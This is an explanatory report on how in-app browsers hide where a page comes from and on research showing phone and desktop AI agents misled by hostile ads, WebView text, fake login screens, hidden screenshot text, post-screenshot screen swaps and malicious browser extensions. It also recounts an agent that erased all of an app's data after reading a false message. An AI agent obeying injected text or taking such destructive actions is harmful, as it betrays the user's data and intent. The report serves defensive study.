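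Chromium, the engine behind Chrome and Android's WebView, divides its work between separate processes. One of them, the renderer, reads the page and runs its scripts. Because any page might be hostile, the renderer runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from the rest of the phone. More privileged code handles tasks such as storage and network connections. To do serious damage, an attacker usually has to take over the renderer and then use a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

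Privileged code that belongs to the browser in Chrome runs inside the host app's process in a WebView, according to Talsec's *CVE-2026-9998 & CVE-2026-9997* (2026). An attacker who escaped from the invoice's renderer could therefore end up inside the chat app, with access to its login tokens, bridges and screen. Talsec sells protection for mobile apps, so it has an interest in making the risk sound serious. But its account fits the Android Developers documentation, which describes WebView rendering pages in a separate process and the system copying data between that process and the app.

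Talsec was writing about two escape flaws that Google fixed in May 2026. CVE-2026-9998 was in Skia, the engine's graphics library, and CVE-2026-9997 was in the code that handles input. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper validation of generative ai output in Google Chromium* (2026) reprints Google's release notice, which rates both as high severity and credits Google with finding them on 14 May.

Google's descriptions also confirm that neither flaw was enough on its own. With either one, an attacker who had already compromised the renderer could potentially use a specially made page to escape the sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-9998 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, and OpenCVE's *Use‑After‑Free in Chrome Input Enables Renderer Sandbox Escape* (2026) both repeat Chrome's wording.

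Google's notices do not confirm that these two flaws affected WebView. The GCVE (2026) record for the Skia flaw lists only desktop systems. Talsec considers Android WebView "likely" to have been affected because it uses the same components. This inference is reasonable but unproven.

A third flaw in the same release, CVE-2026-9888, is better evidence. Google rated it critical and placed it in WebView on Android. The attacker again needs control of the renderer first, according to the official description in OpenCVE's *Use-After-Free in Chrome Android WebView Enables Sandbox Escape* (2026). Red Hat (2026) recorded a similar sandbox escape flaw in Android's WebView in April, and a later Chrome notice, reproduced by FreeBSD, lists another critical WebView flaw.

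According to Talsec, nobody had reported attacks using the Skia or input flaw by 11 November 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the Skia flaw as of 29 May, the day after it was published. For a phone with an up-to-date WebView, careless permissions and exposed bridges are probably the more common danger. But an escape would be much worse for an agent, because code running as the chat app could alter the messages, the payment panel and any address the app displayed above the page.

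### What developers can do, and what remains

**Developers can limit the bridge to listed origins.** Google now recommends a newer bridge, `addWebMessageListener`. The developer gives the WebView a list of origins, and only frames from those origins receive the bridge. Every message includes the sender's origin and whether it came from the main page. If the chat company listed only its own shop, neither the supplier's invoice nor the advertisement could use the bridge. A list of specific https origins should also exclude frames whose generic origin hides their source.

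The list cannot distinguish between authors on the same site. It ignores the path in a web address, so permission for the shop's checkout also covers its customer reviews. If a stranger's review ran as code, or if the shop put an advertiser's script directly in its page instead of in a frame, the bridge would treat that code as the shop's.

According to Android Developers, an app can generally treat messages from a trusted origin as truthful and, in most standard cases, doesn't need to check their contents rigorously. That advice is too lenient for payments, because a legitimate script on the shop's page could pass along an account number that a stranger had typed into a review.

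The old bridge is also still available. An alternative, `postWebMessage`, lets the app name the origin that should receive a message, but it reaches only the main page, and the page has no clear way to verify who sent the message. Android Developers warns against using a wildcard for the origin because this removes the check on which origin receives the message.

**Apps should keep unknown pages out of any WebView that has a bridge.** Google enforces a version of this rule through its app store. In *Remediation for JavaScript Interface Injection Vulnerability*, Google tells developers of affected apps to remove the old bridge from WebViews that load untrusted content or to stop loading such content there. Google may remove apps that miss the deadline.

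According to Chromium, removing the bridge affects scripts only at the next page load, so a page that is already open keeps its access until then.

The app can keep unknown pages out by checking each link's scheme and host against a list and sending unlisted links to the phone's browser. If the app checks every change of address, this should also stop a frame from replacing the page with one from an unlisted site. The method works well for a bank that shows only its own pages, but not for a chat app that opens every link in its own WebView, because users can post links to any site. A listed page can also still contain a frame from an unlisted advertiser.

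Other settings reduce the risk. An app can refuse unencrypted connections, which prevents strangers on the network from rewriting a frame but doesn't limit what the advertiser puts in it. It can also turn off JavaScript, but most interactive pages won't work without it. Android Developers also recommends Safe Browsing, a Google service that warns about addresses known to be dangerous, though its list may not yet include a new phishing page.

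**The chat app can open outside links in a Custom Tab.** The supplier's page then runs in the user's browser, where the chat app's bridge does not exist and the browser handles permission requests. According to OWASP, the page also follows the browser's security model and update cycle. This is the best of the three defences for the invoice because the chat app's developer doesn't have to predict which sites or advertisers will be hostile.

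A Custom Tab protects the chat app better than it protects the user's accounts. According to Talsec, an attacker who escaped Chrome's sandbox would get the browser's cookies and saved logins for every site. But an agent can cause harm in a Custom Tab without a sandbox escape. The user may already be signed in to a supplier's site, so if a comment under an invoice there misleads the agent, the agent can take the wrong action using the user's account.

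## How well do in-app browsers show people where a page comes from?

An address bar is useful because the page below it cannot draw on it. A browser lets each page control every pixel in one area of the screen and keeps the strip above that area for itself. Anything in the page's area can be false, including a perfect copy of the browser's own buttons. Eric Lawrence, who worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer, discusses the boundary between the two areas in text/plain's *The Line of Death* (2017). The boundary's nickname comes from the idea that people who trust only what is above the line will be safe.

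A site supplies some of what the browser displays above the page. It chooses the title, the icon and the part of the address after the host name, and a fraudulent site can put a bank's name in any of these. Only the domain name is good evidence of where a page comes from. Over an encrypted connection, it correctly identifies the site the browser has reached, but it doesn't show that the site belongs to the company the user has in mind, since a stranger could register a domain containing that company's name. Browsers also have faults, and Ismael (2025) calls keeping address bars accurate an ongoing challenge.

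### When the host app draws the bar

The developer of an app that uses a WebView can show the page's domain in a bar above the page, show only the page's title there, or leave out the bar.

Lodderstedt (2010) asked on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, whether people logging in through an embedded browser would see the address bar. Without it, he wrote, they had "no chance to verify the identity" of the server requesting their password. The IETF later published a best practice for OAuth, a common method for letting one service use an account at another. In that document, *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps*, Denniss and Bradley (2017) wrote that apps should make OAuth authorization requests only through an external program, primarily the user's browser.

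Apps can still hide where a page comes from. A bug report by the security researcher mdpsec, *Carrier App AutoVerify + WebView Deep Link Credential Phishing* (2026), describes a link that seemed to come from a mobile carrier's official domain. Tapping it opened the carrier's real app, which displayed an attacker's sign-in page between its own header and footer, with no address bar. This is one person's account of one unnamed app, but it shows why a familiar app is poor evidence of who wrote the page it displays.

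### The test of 25 apps

*On the Usability (In)Security of In-App Browsing Interfaces in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of what in-app browsers display. The researchers manually examined the Android and iPhone versions of 25 well-known apps for chat, social media, email, business and news. Ten used Custom Tabs or SFSafariViewController, and the other 15 used their own browsers.

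The researchers gave each app a set of harmless test pages and ran eight tests. The first test checked how the app displayed a link before the user tapped it. About 30% of the apps did not show the complete address, and Weibo replaced every link with the same label. Another 30% showed the complete address but added the page's title or icon, which the site's owner can use to mislead people.

The other seven tests were about the open page. Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit, three of the ten apps, switched to a home-made browser on Android phones without Chrome, so the counts in the table are out of 18.

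| Test | Home-made browsers in 18 Android apps | Custom Tabs and SFSafariViewController |
|---|---|---|
| Address or domain name | 8 showed it; 10 did not | Always showed the domain |
| Sign that the connection is encrypted | 3 showed a lock and 3 the text "https"; 12 showed nothing | Lock icon |
| Sign that the connection is not encrypted | 1 showed a warning and 2 the text "http"; 15 showed nothing | Warning icon or "Not Secure" |
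| Faulty certificate | 15 refused the page or asked the user; 1 passed it to the phone's browser; 2 failed | Warned, and made it awkward to continue |
| Lock symbol in the page's title | 11 showed it with nothing to contradict it | Custom Tabs could show it, but beside a real warning; SFSafariViewController showed no title |
| Very long subdomain | 1 kept the real domain in view; 8 cut it off; 9 showed only the title | Kept the real domain in view |
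| Extra warning on login pages | 2 warned on both encrypted and unencrypted pages | Custom Tabs: none. SFSafariViewController: only on unencrypted pages |

The most important problem is that ten apps didn't show the page's domain name. Most of them showed only the page's title, which the page's author writes, and at least one had no bar at all. Nine of the ten were Chinese. Their developers had a reason to build their own browsers, because Custom Tabs depend on Chrome, which is not available in mainland China, but that doesn't explain why they left out the domain. The apps that did show an address updated it correctly when the page redirected to another site.

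The subdomain test shows how a true address can mislead. The owner of a domain can add almost any words to the left of it, so the right-hand end of the host name identifies the owner. If an app on a narrow screen shows the start of a long host name and cuts off the end, people can't see who owns the domain. Among Android apps with home-made browsers, only LINE avoided this.

The apps did best with faulty certificates. A certificate is a file a site uses to prove that it controls its domain name, and the researchers tested ones that had expired, belonged to another host or had no recognised issuer. Only Alipay and Zhihu failed, and only on Android. Alipay opened a page whose certificate belonged to a different host, and Zhihu showed the same general notice for every outside site. Eight of the Android apps let the user continue past the warning and then remembered that choice. Of these, only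 Facebook's kept showing that something was wrong.

With Custom Tabs and SFSafariViewController, if a user accepted a faulty certificate in one app, other apps that used the same component would open that address without a warning.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the ten apps were generally secure and that nearly all the home-made browsers had problems. The gap in the table supports this, though the grades were the researchers' own judgement, based partly on web standards for mobile browsers. They did not test users, so the study shows what information was on the screen, not whether anyone was deceived.

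### What the developers said

The researchers reported their findings to the developers of 12 apps. Most agreed with the findings but did not accept them as vulnerabilities.

Facebook's security team said the report on Messenger did not qualify for a reward because the attack relied on deceiving the user. It added that the company already had a system for detecting malicious links. Snapchat described the problem as the lack of an extra defence and gave it no priority. LinkedIn said it would consider changes. Tencent, which makes WeChat and QQ, said it knew about the problem. Weibo's owner closed the report without explanation. ByteDance said its news app followed "the industry's standard" but promised to tell the product team.

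Facebook's answer is weak because a system that looks for malicious links will miss some, and users who cannot see the domain have no way to catch those. The company also knew how to build a better bar, since its main app did well in nearly every test while Messenger did not.

By the time the researchers prepared their report in February 2021, Instagram had added signs showing whether a page was encrypted. In 2022, Krause found that the app was adding scripts to other companies' pages, which the signs did not indicate.

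### How far the results still hold

The observations are nearly six years old, and any of the 25 apps may have changed its browser since. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of all eight tests.

The closest later work covers only certificates. In *Deep Dive into In-app Browsers* (2025), Lee, Hur and Kwon tested 20 popular Android and iPhone apps with 115 specially made certificate chains, 87 of which broke the technical standard. Android apps using WebView accepted 77% of the faulty chains, far more than iPhone apps or mainstream browsers. The researchers traced this to WebView's reliance on Android's own certificate checks, which they describe as minimal. They also found that WebView reused stored certificates in a way that could bypass checks, and reported this to vendors including Google, who accepted it as a security vulnerability.

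This is compatible with the good certificate results from 2021, because the earlier study tested three simple errors and the later one tested many subtler faults. An app can reject an expired certificate and still accept a badly formed one, so the bar could show the correct domain while the connection led to an impostor.

Some apps probably still use home-made browsers. Kuchhal and colleagues found in 2024 that some popular third-party components had moved to Custom Tabs, but others that would benefit from the move, including some for financial services, had not.

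### Do people notice the signs?

Even a perfect address bar helps only if people use it, and the evidence from full browsers is discouraging. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) studied the company name that Chrome then showed beside the address of sites with an Extended Validation certificate. A company had to prove its legal identity to get the certificate, so a fake site would normally lack the name, and careful users were supposed to notice.

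For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of users and kept it for a comparison group of the same size, with millions of copies of the browser in each group. Hiding the name didn't seem to make people hesitate, as it should have if they relied on it. Those who couldn't see it submitted forms at almost exactly the same rate as those who could (43.49%, against 43.45%), and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they left pages, downloaded files or let Chrome fill in their card details. The clearest difference was that people who saw the name opened Chrome's panel of site information more often, perhaps because they clicked the larger label by accident. Browsers later dropped the label, as *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) recounts.

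The experiment used genuine sites at their correct addresses, so it could not test what people do when the address is wrong. For a survey in the same paper, the researchers showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service. Asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and only 13% correctly went by the address. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, including one that left only "tinyurl.com" at the left of the bar, but none made a significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. Respondents risked nothing by misjudging a picture, which may have made them less careful, but being asked about the page should have made them more attentive than usual.

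People did notice the padlock, but they misread it. It meant that the connection was encrypted, and a fraudulent site can encrypt its connection too. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users, in which only 11% understood the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more. When people were shown an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock in the address bar, 44% mentioned the padlock in explaining how far they trusted the shop, and 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 50% without the padlock. Asked where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, only 6% chose the address.

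The padlock did influence people, at least in a survey that drew attention to security, but often for the wrong reason. Among those who mentioned it, 88% of people who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. In 2023, Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* described research that found an even lower rate of understanding, 5% of British adults.

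In 2023, Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that the desktop version of Chrome 117, due that September, would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon. According to BetaNews' *Google is changing the lock icon in Chrome*, Google made the change because encryption had become so common that "security should be the default state" and because site settings should be easier to find. Chrome would still warn about insecure connections, according to TechSpot. The 2021 test for a lock icon is therefore out of date. A home-made browser is no longer much worse than Chrome for lacking the icon, but it is still much worse if it gives no warning on an unencrypted page.

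Warnings that interrupt people seem to work better than signs they have to look for, and Thompson and colleagues recommend them for suspicious sites. A small study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), offers some support. When shown a full-page warning about a site's connection, five participants chose the button marked "Back to safety" and none chose "Advanced". But the design of the buttons may have influenced their choices. One participant said he would accept the option to proceed to an unsafe site if it was green.

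### Pages that imitate a browser

A page can draw anything in its own area, including a complete browser window with a false address and a padlock. This is called a picture-in-picture attack. The real address bar is still there above it, but the viewer may look at the false one.

Lawrence describes a large financial company that passed a printed example of a fake window inside a real one around its information security department. Nobody there could tell that it was fake. Lawrence could, but only because the fake window was in the style of Windows XP and the real one was in the style of Windows Vista. Thompson and colleagues summarise an early experiment with 27 people, in which the company name in Internet Explorer's address bar did not help participants detect such attacks, even after training.

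Attackers can also imitate a small part of an interface. Microsoft's Outlook.com marked messages from trusted senders with a notice inside the message area, and phishers put copies of the notice in their own messages.

How much harm a fake browser prompt can do depends on what the real one does. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* points out that a page can draw a fake request for permission to use the camera, but pressing its button grants nothing. Covering the site's name on a real request is more dangerous, because the user's answer takes effect. A fake password box works on its own, because the user types the password directly into the attacker's page.

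Phones make imitation easier. Lawrence argues that because screen space is limited, virtually all mobile systems lack an area that people can always trust, so one app can imitate another or the system itself. Full-screen mode creates the same problem on computers. An in-app browser without an address bar is even worse, because when a page draws a fake bar, there is no real one above it to expose the fake.

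### What a good indicator needs

An origin indicator is anything that tells the viewer where content comes from. The evidence points to four requirements.

An in-app browser has to show a page's domain name for as long as the page is open, but ten of the 18 custom-built ones failed to show it. Email programs have the same fault. According to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026), they may show a field such as the sender's address in full, cut it short or hide it, depending on their configuration.

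An in-app browser's address bar has to show enough of the address to identify the site's owner. It can leave out the path without much loss, but it must keep the end of the host name.

An indicator of a page's origin has to be outside the page's control, which rules out page titles and icons. In a WebView, the viewer also has to trust the host app's developer. Custom Tabs and SFSafariViewController come closest to meeting these requirements, provided the host app does not draw over them.

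Finally, people have to notice and understand the indicator, and full browsers do badly at this too. The Chromium project acknowledges that users have a poor understanding of the line between browser and page, and that familiar logos and account names influence them more than an element's position. It therefore prefers warnings to reassuring signs, partly because attackers have less reason to fake a warning, though some support scams do. But a browser can warn only about problems it detects. If a stranger registers a plausible domain, obtains a valid certificate and copies the supplier's invoice, the browser may detect nothing wrong, and the user's only clue is the domain name, which most people in the survey overlooked.

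## What does an agent's view of the screen leave out, and how has that misled it?

An agent may never receive a page's domain name, which people can usually read, though they often overlook it. The software that runs the agent sends the model a description of the screen, and every kind of description leaves out some of the evidence about which app or page drew each part.

The agent's software could supply a screenshot, the accessibility tree, the DOM or a list of open windows. None of these separates all six layers of the invoice screen.

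### What each input keeps and loses

A screenshot keeps everything visible in the right place, but its pixels don't record who supplied them. The model has to infer the boundaries between different parties' content from appearance, and anyone who can draw in one layer can imitate the look of another.

A screenshot can also contain things that the user can't see. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, the July 2026 study of phone agents, Zhang and colleagues point out that the screenshot is a full rectangle, while the phone's display has rounded corners and a gap for the camera. Text in those hidden areas still reaches the model, as does text too faint for a person to notice, so a user watching the agent work may not see everything the agent reads.

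An agent can get more from the accessibility tree, which on Android includes each element's text, position and identifier, and the app showing it. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of information to find particular elements in particular apps. The same information would help an agent tell the chat app's payment button from another app's.

App and element names help an agent much less when a web page is open inside a chat app. The page is in the chat app's window, so the app's name doesn't distinguish a supplier's button from an advertiser's. The page's own code sets the element names, so an advertiser can call its button anything.

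Agents' developers often shorten the tree before the model reads it, which leaves out more information. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent called MobA kept only the elements a user can operate, and dropped other text or merged it with buttons. Another agent, AutoDroid, merged several emails into a single element. When messages from different people are merged this way, the model can't tell who wrote which.

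Adding the page's address to the agent's view would help, even though a WebView can report it inaccurately. It is not established whether Android or iOS passes that address to an agent outside the app. If the chat app used a Custom Tab instead of a WebView, the agent could at least read the domain name in the browser's toolbar.

The DOM is the best source on the origin of content, because software that can read it can also read the page's address and distinguish a frame from the page around it. But phone agents rarely have access to the DOM, and it covers only the page, so it doesn't include a notification that covers the payment button.

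On a desktop computer, the agent's software can also ask for a list of open windows. A new entry may show that another program has put something on the screen. But Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, found that the desktop in Ubuntu, a version of Linux, draws notifications without creating ordinary windows, so they appear in a screenshot but not in the list.

| Input | What it keeps about who drew what | What it loses | Address of a page in a WebView |
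|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Only the signs that each party chose to draw | All record of ownership | Only if the host app displays it |
| Accessibility tree | The app, and each element's type and position | Who wrote the labels; any elements that the agent's software drops | Not established for Android or iOS |
| DOM | The page's address and its frames | Everything outside the page; the authors of text within one origin | Usually no DOM on a phone; available in a browser that the agent drives |
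| List of open windows | The windows that programs have opened, and their titles | Some notifications; everything inside a window | No |

An agent could combine these inputs. On a desktop computer, the DOM would identify the advertisement's frame and a screenshot would show the notification on top of it. But no combination would show that a customer, rather than the supplier, wrote the comment, because the comment shares the supplier's origin.

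### Advertisements and web pages inside apps

Du and colleagues ran the test closest to the invoice example. They asked eight phone agents to write a note and exposed them to an unrelated instruction through an advertisement, a WebView, an email or a WhatsApp message. The attacker had no special access to the phone, and the apps' developers were honest.

They ran each agent ten times with each kind of content, so each row in the table covers 80 runs. They recorded whether the instruction reached the agent's input, whether the agent's reasoning included a plan to follow it, and whether the agent followed it.

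| Where the instruction appeared | Reached the agent | Agent planned to follow it | Agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen advertisement during the task | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| Banner advertisement | 79 | 54 | 52 |
| WebView | 77 | 54 | 50 |
| Full-screen advertisement as the app opened | 80 | 26 | 25 |
| Email | 68 | 14 | 10 |
| WhatsApp message | 76 | 14 | 9 |

The agents almost always received the hostile text, so the differences come mainly from what they did with it. Full-screen advertisements worked three times as often in the middle of a task as at the start. Du and colleagues suggest that agents follow the user's request more closely just after receiving it. That may be right, but the opening advertisements also closed by themselves after a short time, so an agent could avoid them by waiting.

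The WebView results varied widely by agent. AutoDroid and DroidBot-GPT followed the instruction in two of their ten runs, while MobA and Mobile-Agent-E followed it every time. In some of the runs where the agent didn't follow the instruction, the switch from the app to the WebView seems to have helped it recognise the content as irrelevant and go back to the note. A visible boundary between app and page can therefore help even an agent that doesn't know the page's address.

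Of the 19 successful attacks through email and WhatsApp, 16 were against Mobile-Agent-E. These channels may look much safer partly because some of the other agents could work in only one app at a time and would have struggled to follow an instruction in a message even if they had believed it. Du and colleagues gave each agent harmless versions of the tasks to try to separate good judgement from inability. Mobile-Agent-E completed all of them and was also the easiest to exploit.

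In another of their tests, an agent lost track of whose page it was using. An advertisement in a notes app led to a web page that looked like the app, and Mobile-Agent-E carried on with its task and typed the user's note into the attacker's page. In a second version, the page imitated the app's login screen. Still trying to do what the user had asked, the eight agents gave the attacker the user's login details in 41 of 80 runs in total.

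The paper's main table and text differ on some agents, but the results in the table above are consistent with the paper's averages. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. When Du and colleagues changed the model inside one agent, M3A, the advertisement worked seven or eight times out of ten with two versions of GPT-4.1 and with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

It never worked with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, probably because Gemini was failing to use the text on the screen at all. Gemini also ignored on-screen text that reminded it to follow the user's request and avoid the advertisements. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini was the safest of the four, and the same failure would be a serious handicap for an agent that had to read an invoice.

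### False text in an ordinary place

An advertisement has a border and usually looks like an advertisement. A product description or customer comment appears where the app always puts such text, so its position gives the agent no reason to suspect it.

Liu and colleagues built a test for this problem called AgentHazard. Their software replaced text in existing Android apps, but only where an outsider could normally write, such as in posts and product listings. It made the same change to both the screenshot and the list of elements, so comparing the two would not have exposed it.

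The researchers tested seven agents on 58 tasks in eight apps. The false text was either a bare instruction, an instruction connected to the user's task, or text written by human experts, which often posed as a message from the app or the phone's system. Bare instructions misled the agents in 9.8% of cases on average, instructions connected to the task in 24.8%, and the experts' text in 28.8%. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that an attacker who can guess the user's task needs little skill.

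Without interference, the agents completed only 25.9% of the tasks on average. The experts' text lowered that by 9.9 percentage points, more than a third of the original rate. It worked best when it led an agent to stop early, which happened in about 43% of cases.

One false message led an agent to do more harm than stopping early. Liu and colleagues asked Aria UI, an agent running on GPT-4o, to delete one recipe from a recipe app. The agent read a false message that the task could not be done and concluded that the app was broken. To repair it, the agent opened the phone's settings and erased all of the app's data, including every recipe. The message contained no instruction to do any of this.

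The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to look for suspicious content in screenshots. It flagged 98.3% of the screens with a hostile pop-up window, but only 37.9% of those with altered text in an ordinary place. It also flagged 10.3% of the screens with nothing wrong. A filter that searches for odd-looking elements will therefore miss most of the text that an outsider can post through normal channels.

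### Whether the picture helps or hurts

If screenshots carry so much hostile content, an agent might seem safer reading only a text description. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same models text, a picture or both for single-step tasks built from 210 screenshots of 14 popular commercial apps.

False content misled GPT-4o in 29% of cases with text alone, 42% with the picture and 44% with both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was misled less often, in 16%, 22% and 23% of cases respectively. Liu and colleagues think that models accept what they see in a picture too readily, and that the matching text then seems to confirm it. Agreement between the picture and the text is poor evidence for an agent when the same stranger's words appear in both.

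With no hostile content present, GPT-4o and Claude chose the right action less often when the picture was removed. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time from the picture and 62% from text alone. Claude was right 82% of the time with both inputs and 73% with text alone.

Du and colleagues tested two agents from the same project, M3A and T3A, which differ mainly in that T3A receives no picture of the screen. The instruction in the WebView worked nine times out of ten on M3A and three times on T3A. Full-screen advertisements in the middle of the task, however, worked eight times on M3A and nine on T3A. Text-only input can keep some hostile content out, but it doesn't help the agent judge what gets through.

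The same caution applies to shortened trees. MobA escaped several of the attacks because its software had removed the hostile text before the model could read it. But the software selected elements by whether a user could operate them, not by who wrote them, so it could also remove the supplier's name or the due date from an invoice.

AgentHazard tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. Four of its seven agents also appear in Du and colleagues' study, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

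### A malicious app on the same phone

The attackers discussed so far can place text in a legitimate app. Zhang and colleagues examined a stronger attacker, whose own app must already be on the user's phone for the attacks to work.

The researchers tested five open-source frameworks for building phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In each, software on a computer takes screenshots of the phone and sends commands to it through a connection that Android provides for developers. They tried seven kinds of attack 20 times each on every framework, and each framework was vulnerable to at least six of them.

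| What the malicious app did | Frameworks exposed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed text too faint for people to see | 5 | The model read the text |
| Placed text in areas that the display hides | 5 | The agent recognised the text |
| Covered an app with a fake login screen | 5 | The agent tried to log in there |
| Altered the screenshot before the model received it | 4 | The model recognised the added content |
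| Intercepted text on its way to the phone's keyboard | 3 | The app captured private details |
| Read text as the agent entered it | 5 | The app captured private details |
| Caused a command to run on the computer | 4 | A harmless program opened |

The third column matters because the two hidden-text tests measured whether models read the text, not whether they obeyed it. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 attempts, so such text can reach a fairly recent model without the user noticing.

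The fake login screen is the clearest case of an agent mistaking one party's layer for another's. The user had asked the agent to log in to WeChat, a messaging app. The malicious app covered WeChat with a copy of its login screen, which looked the same as the real one to an agent working from the picture alone. All five agents entered the user's details in all 20 runs.

Android can report which app is in front, so it could have supplied the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents check this before and after each action and keep a list of the apps they expect to use for the task. The check should catch a fake WeChat that belongs to another app, but it would not catch a fake page in the chat app's WebView, because the chat app would still be in front.

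They found no equivalent check for the contents of the screen. Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign that distinguishes a genuine system message from one that another app has drawn. The researchers suggest that the system could cryptographically sign important parts of the interface or display sensitive messages in a protected environment. Both would require changing the platform, not just the agents.

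Some of the other weaknesses are easier to repair because they are faults in how particular software moves data around, which better engineering can remove. MobA largely avoided the altered screenshots because it sent each image straight to the computer without saving it on the phone first. Open-AutoGLM avoided the last attack in the table because of how it encoded text. A more careful model could not remove these faults, because the false screenshot would be its only view of the phone.

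The risk from these attacks depends partly on what the malicious app is allowed to do. Displaying faint text over other apps requires a permission that Android does not grant by default, which is why Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) left overlays out of their own tests of phone agents in *MobileProbe*. But one of the attacks, intercepting text on its way to the keyboard, needed no permission. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results do not carry over directly to assistants built into phones or to agents on iOS, which work under different rules.

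### When the screen changes before the click

Even a complete and accurate description of the screen goes out of date while the model processes it. In the invoice example, the agent might correctly choose the payment button, but a notification could slide over it before the tap arrives.

Xu measured this delay on an Ubuntu desktop with Claude Opus 4.6, using ten tasks from OSWorld, a standard test for agents that operate computers. The time between the screenshot and the resulting action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

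He then tested whether an attacker could use the delay to redirect a click. The attacker's program was already running under the user's account, without administrator rights. It made one of three changes after the agent took its screenshot.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false message covered the whole screen | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Another window covered the button | 100% | 58% | 0% |
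| The web page changed without looking different | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent's click served the attacker. Xu had positioned the window to match where Claude usually clicked, and the other models clicked slightly lower, so the low figures in the second row are not evidence of better judgement.

Smaller interruptions did less harm. In 90 runs with Claude, neither a banner in the corner of the screen nor a warning box in the middle ever intercepted a click, though the warning box often stopped the agent from finishing its task. So an ordinary notification is dangerous mainly when it appears exactly where the agent is about to click.

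In all of these attacks, the model worked from a genuine screen and could choose the right button. Training it to distrust suspicious text would not help, because the screenshot contained none.

As a defence, Xu's software takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the old one, first around the target and then across the rest of the screen. It also compares the lists of open windows. If something has changed too much, it cancels the click. The check takes less than a tenth of a second.

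With Claude, the defense stopped every attack in 180 runs involving notifications, message boxes and windows. No single comparison was enough. Comparing screenshots could reveal a notification that was missing from the window list. Comparing window lists also missed the window over the button, because the attacker's window was listed both before and after the change.

When the page changed without looking different, the defence cancelled only one of 45 clicks, and that was because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. Xu proposes also checking the DOM, but a phone agent usually has no DOM to check. If the chat app shows the invoice in a WebView, scripts from either the chat app or the supplier could make this kind of change, and an agent that compared screenshots would not notice it.

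False alarms may also be more common than the tests suggest. Xu found none in 30 runs without an attacker, but the desktop in those runs had little on-screen movement. An invoice page with a moving advertisement changes constantly, and the software would have to ignore that movement without also ignoring a new message in the same place.

### Browser extensions as another layer

A browser extension is an add-on that a user installs, for example to block ads. Many extensions can alter the pages the browser displays, so they are another possible source of changes to the supplier's page after it arrives.

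A browser extension may be able to take control of an agent. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes BragJack, a set of demonstrations by the security company Forever Security. In these demonstrations, one extension could take control of AI features in five products: Gemini Live in Google's Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome.

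In each product, a browser component has abilities such as reading the screen or taking actions, and it accepts commands from one trusted web page that belongs to the vendor. Extensions aren't supposed to command that component, but the researchers' extension could use two commonly requested permissions to alter the trusted page and send commands from it. The commands came from the correct origin, although the vendor had not written them.

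The same weakness arises when a host app adds scripts to a page in a WebView. In BragJack, however, the affected page was the one that sends the agent its instructions, so the attacker didn't have to manipulate the model.

The extension could direct the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could instead read files and switch on the camera and microphone. It could also read files in Comet. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July.

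The findings about Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. The company said it received a reward for each of the five, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, which suggests that the vendors took the reports seriously. These were demonstrations, not known attacks on users, and they work only if the victim already has the malicious extension.

The security company LayerX reported a related problem in Anthropic's Claude extension, according to CyberScoop. LayerX said the extension accepted messages from scripts in the right origin without checking who was running them. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore pass hidden instructions to Claude.

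The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports a further demonstration from November, in which an extension could approve prompts and run code through Claude's desktop app. If an extension can approve a prompt, an approval no longer proves that the user agreed.

### Research projects and products

The phone agents that Du, Liu, Zhang and their colleagues tested came from academic or open-source projects. Xu used commercial models, but in a research set-up rather than in the products that the companies sell. BragJack and the related extension flaws concern products, but they are failures to control who can command an agent, so they don't show how well the agent judges what it reads.

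Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes how instructions in a screenshot could take control of the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it three weeks later. It also found that Fellou, another AI browser, could pick up hostile instructions from a web page. Brave makes a competing browser, so it has an interest in publicising its rivals' faults, but the Comet case shows that the gap between what people and models see has affected a product as well as research software.

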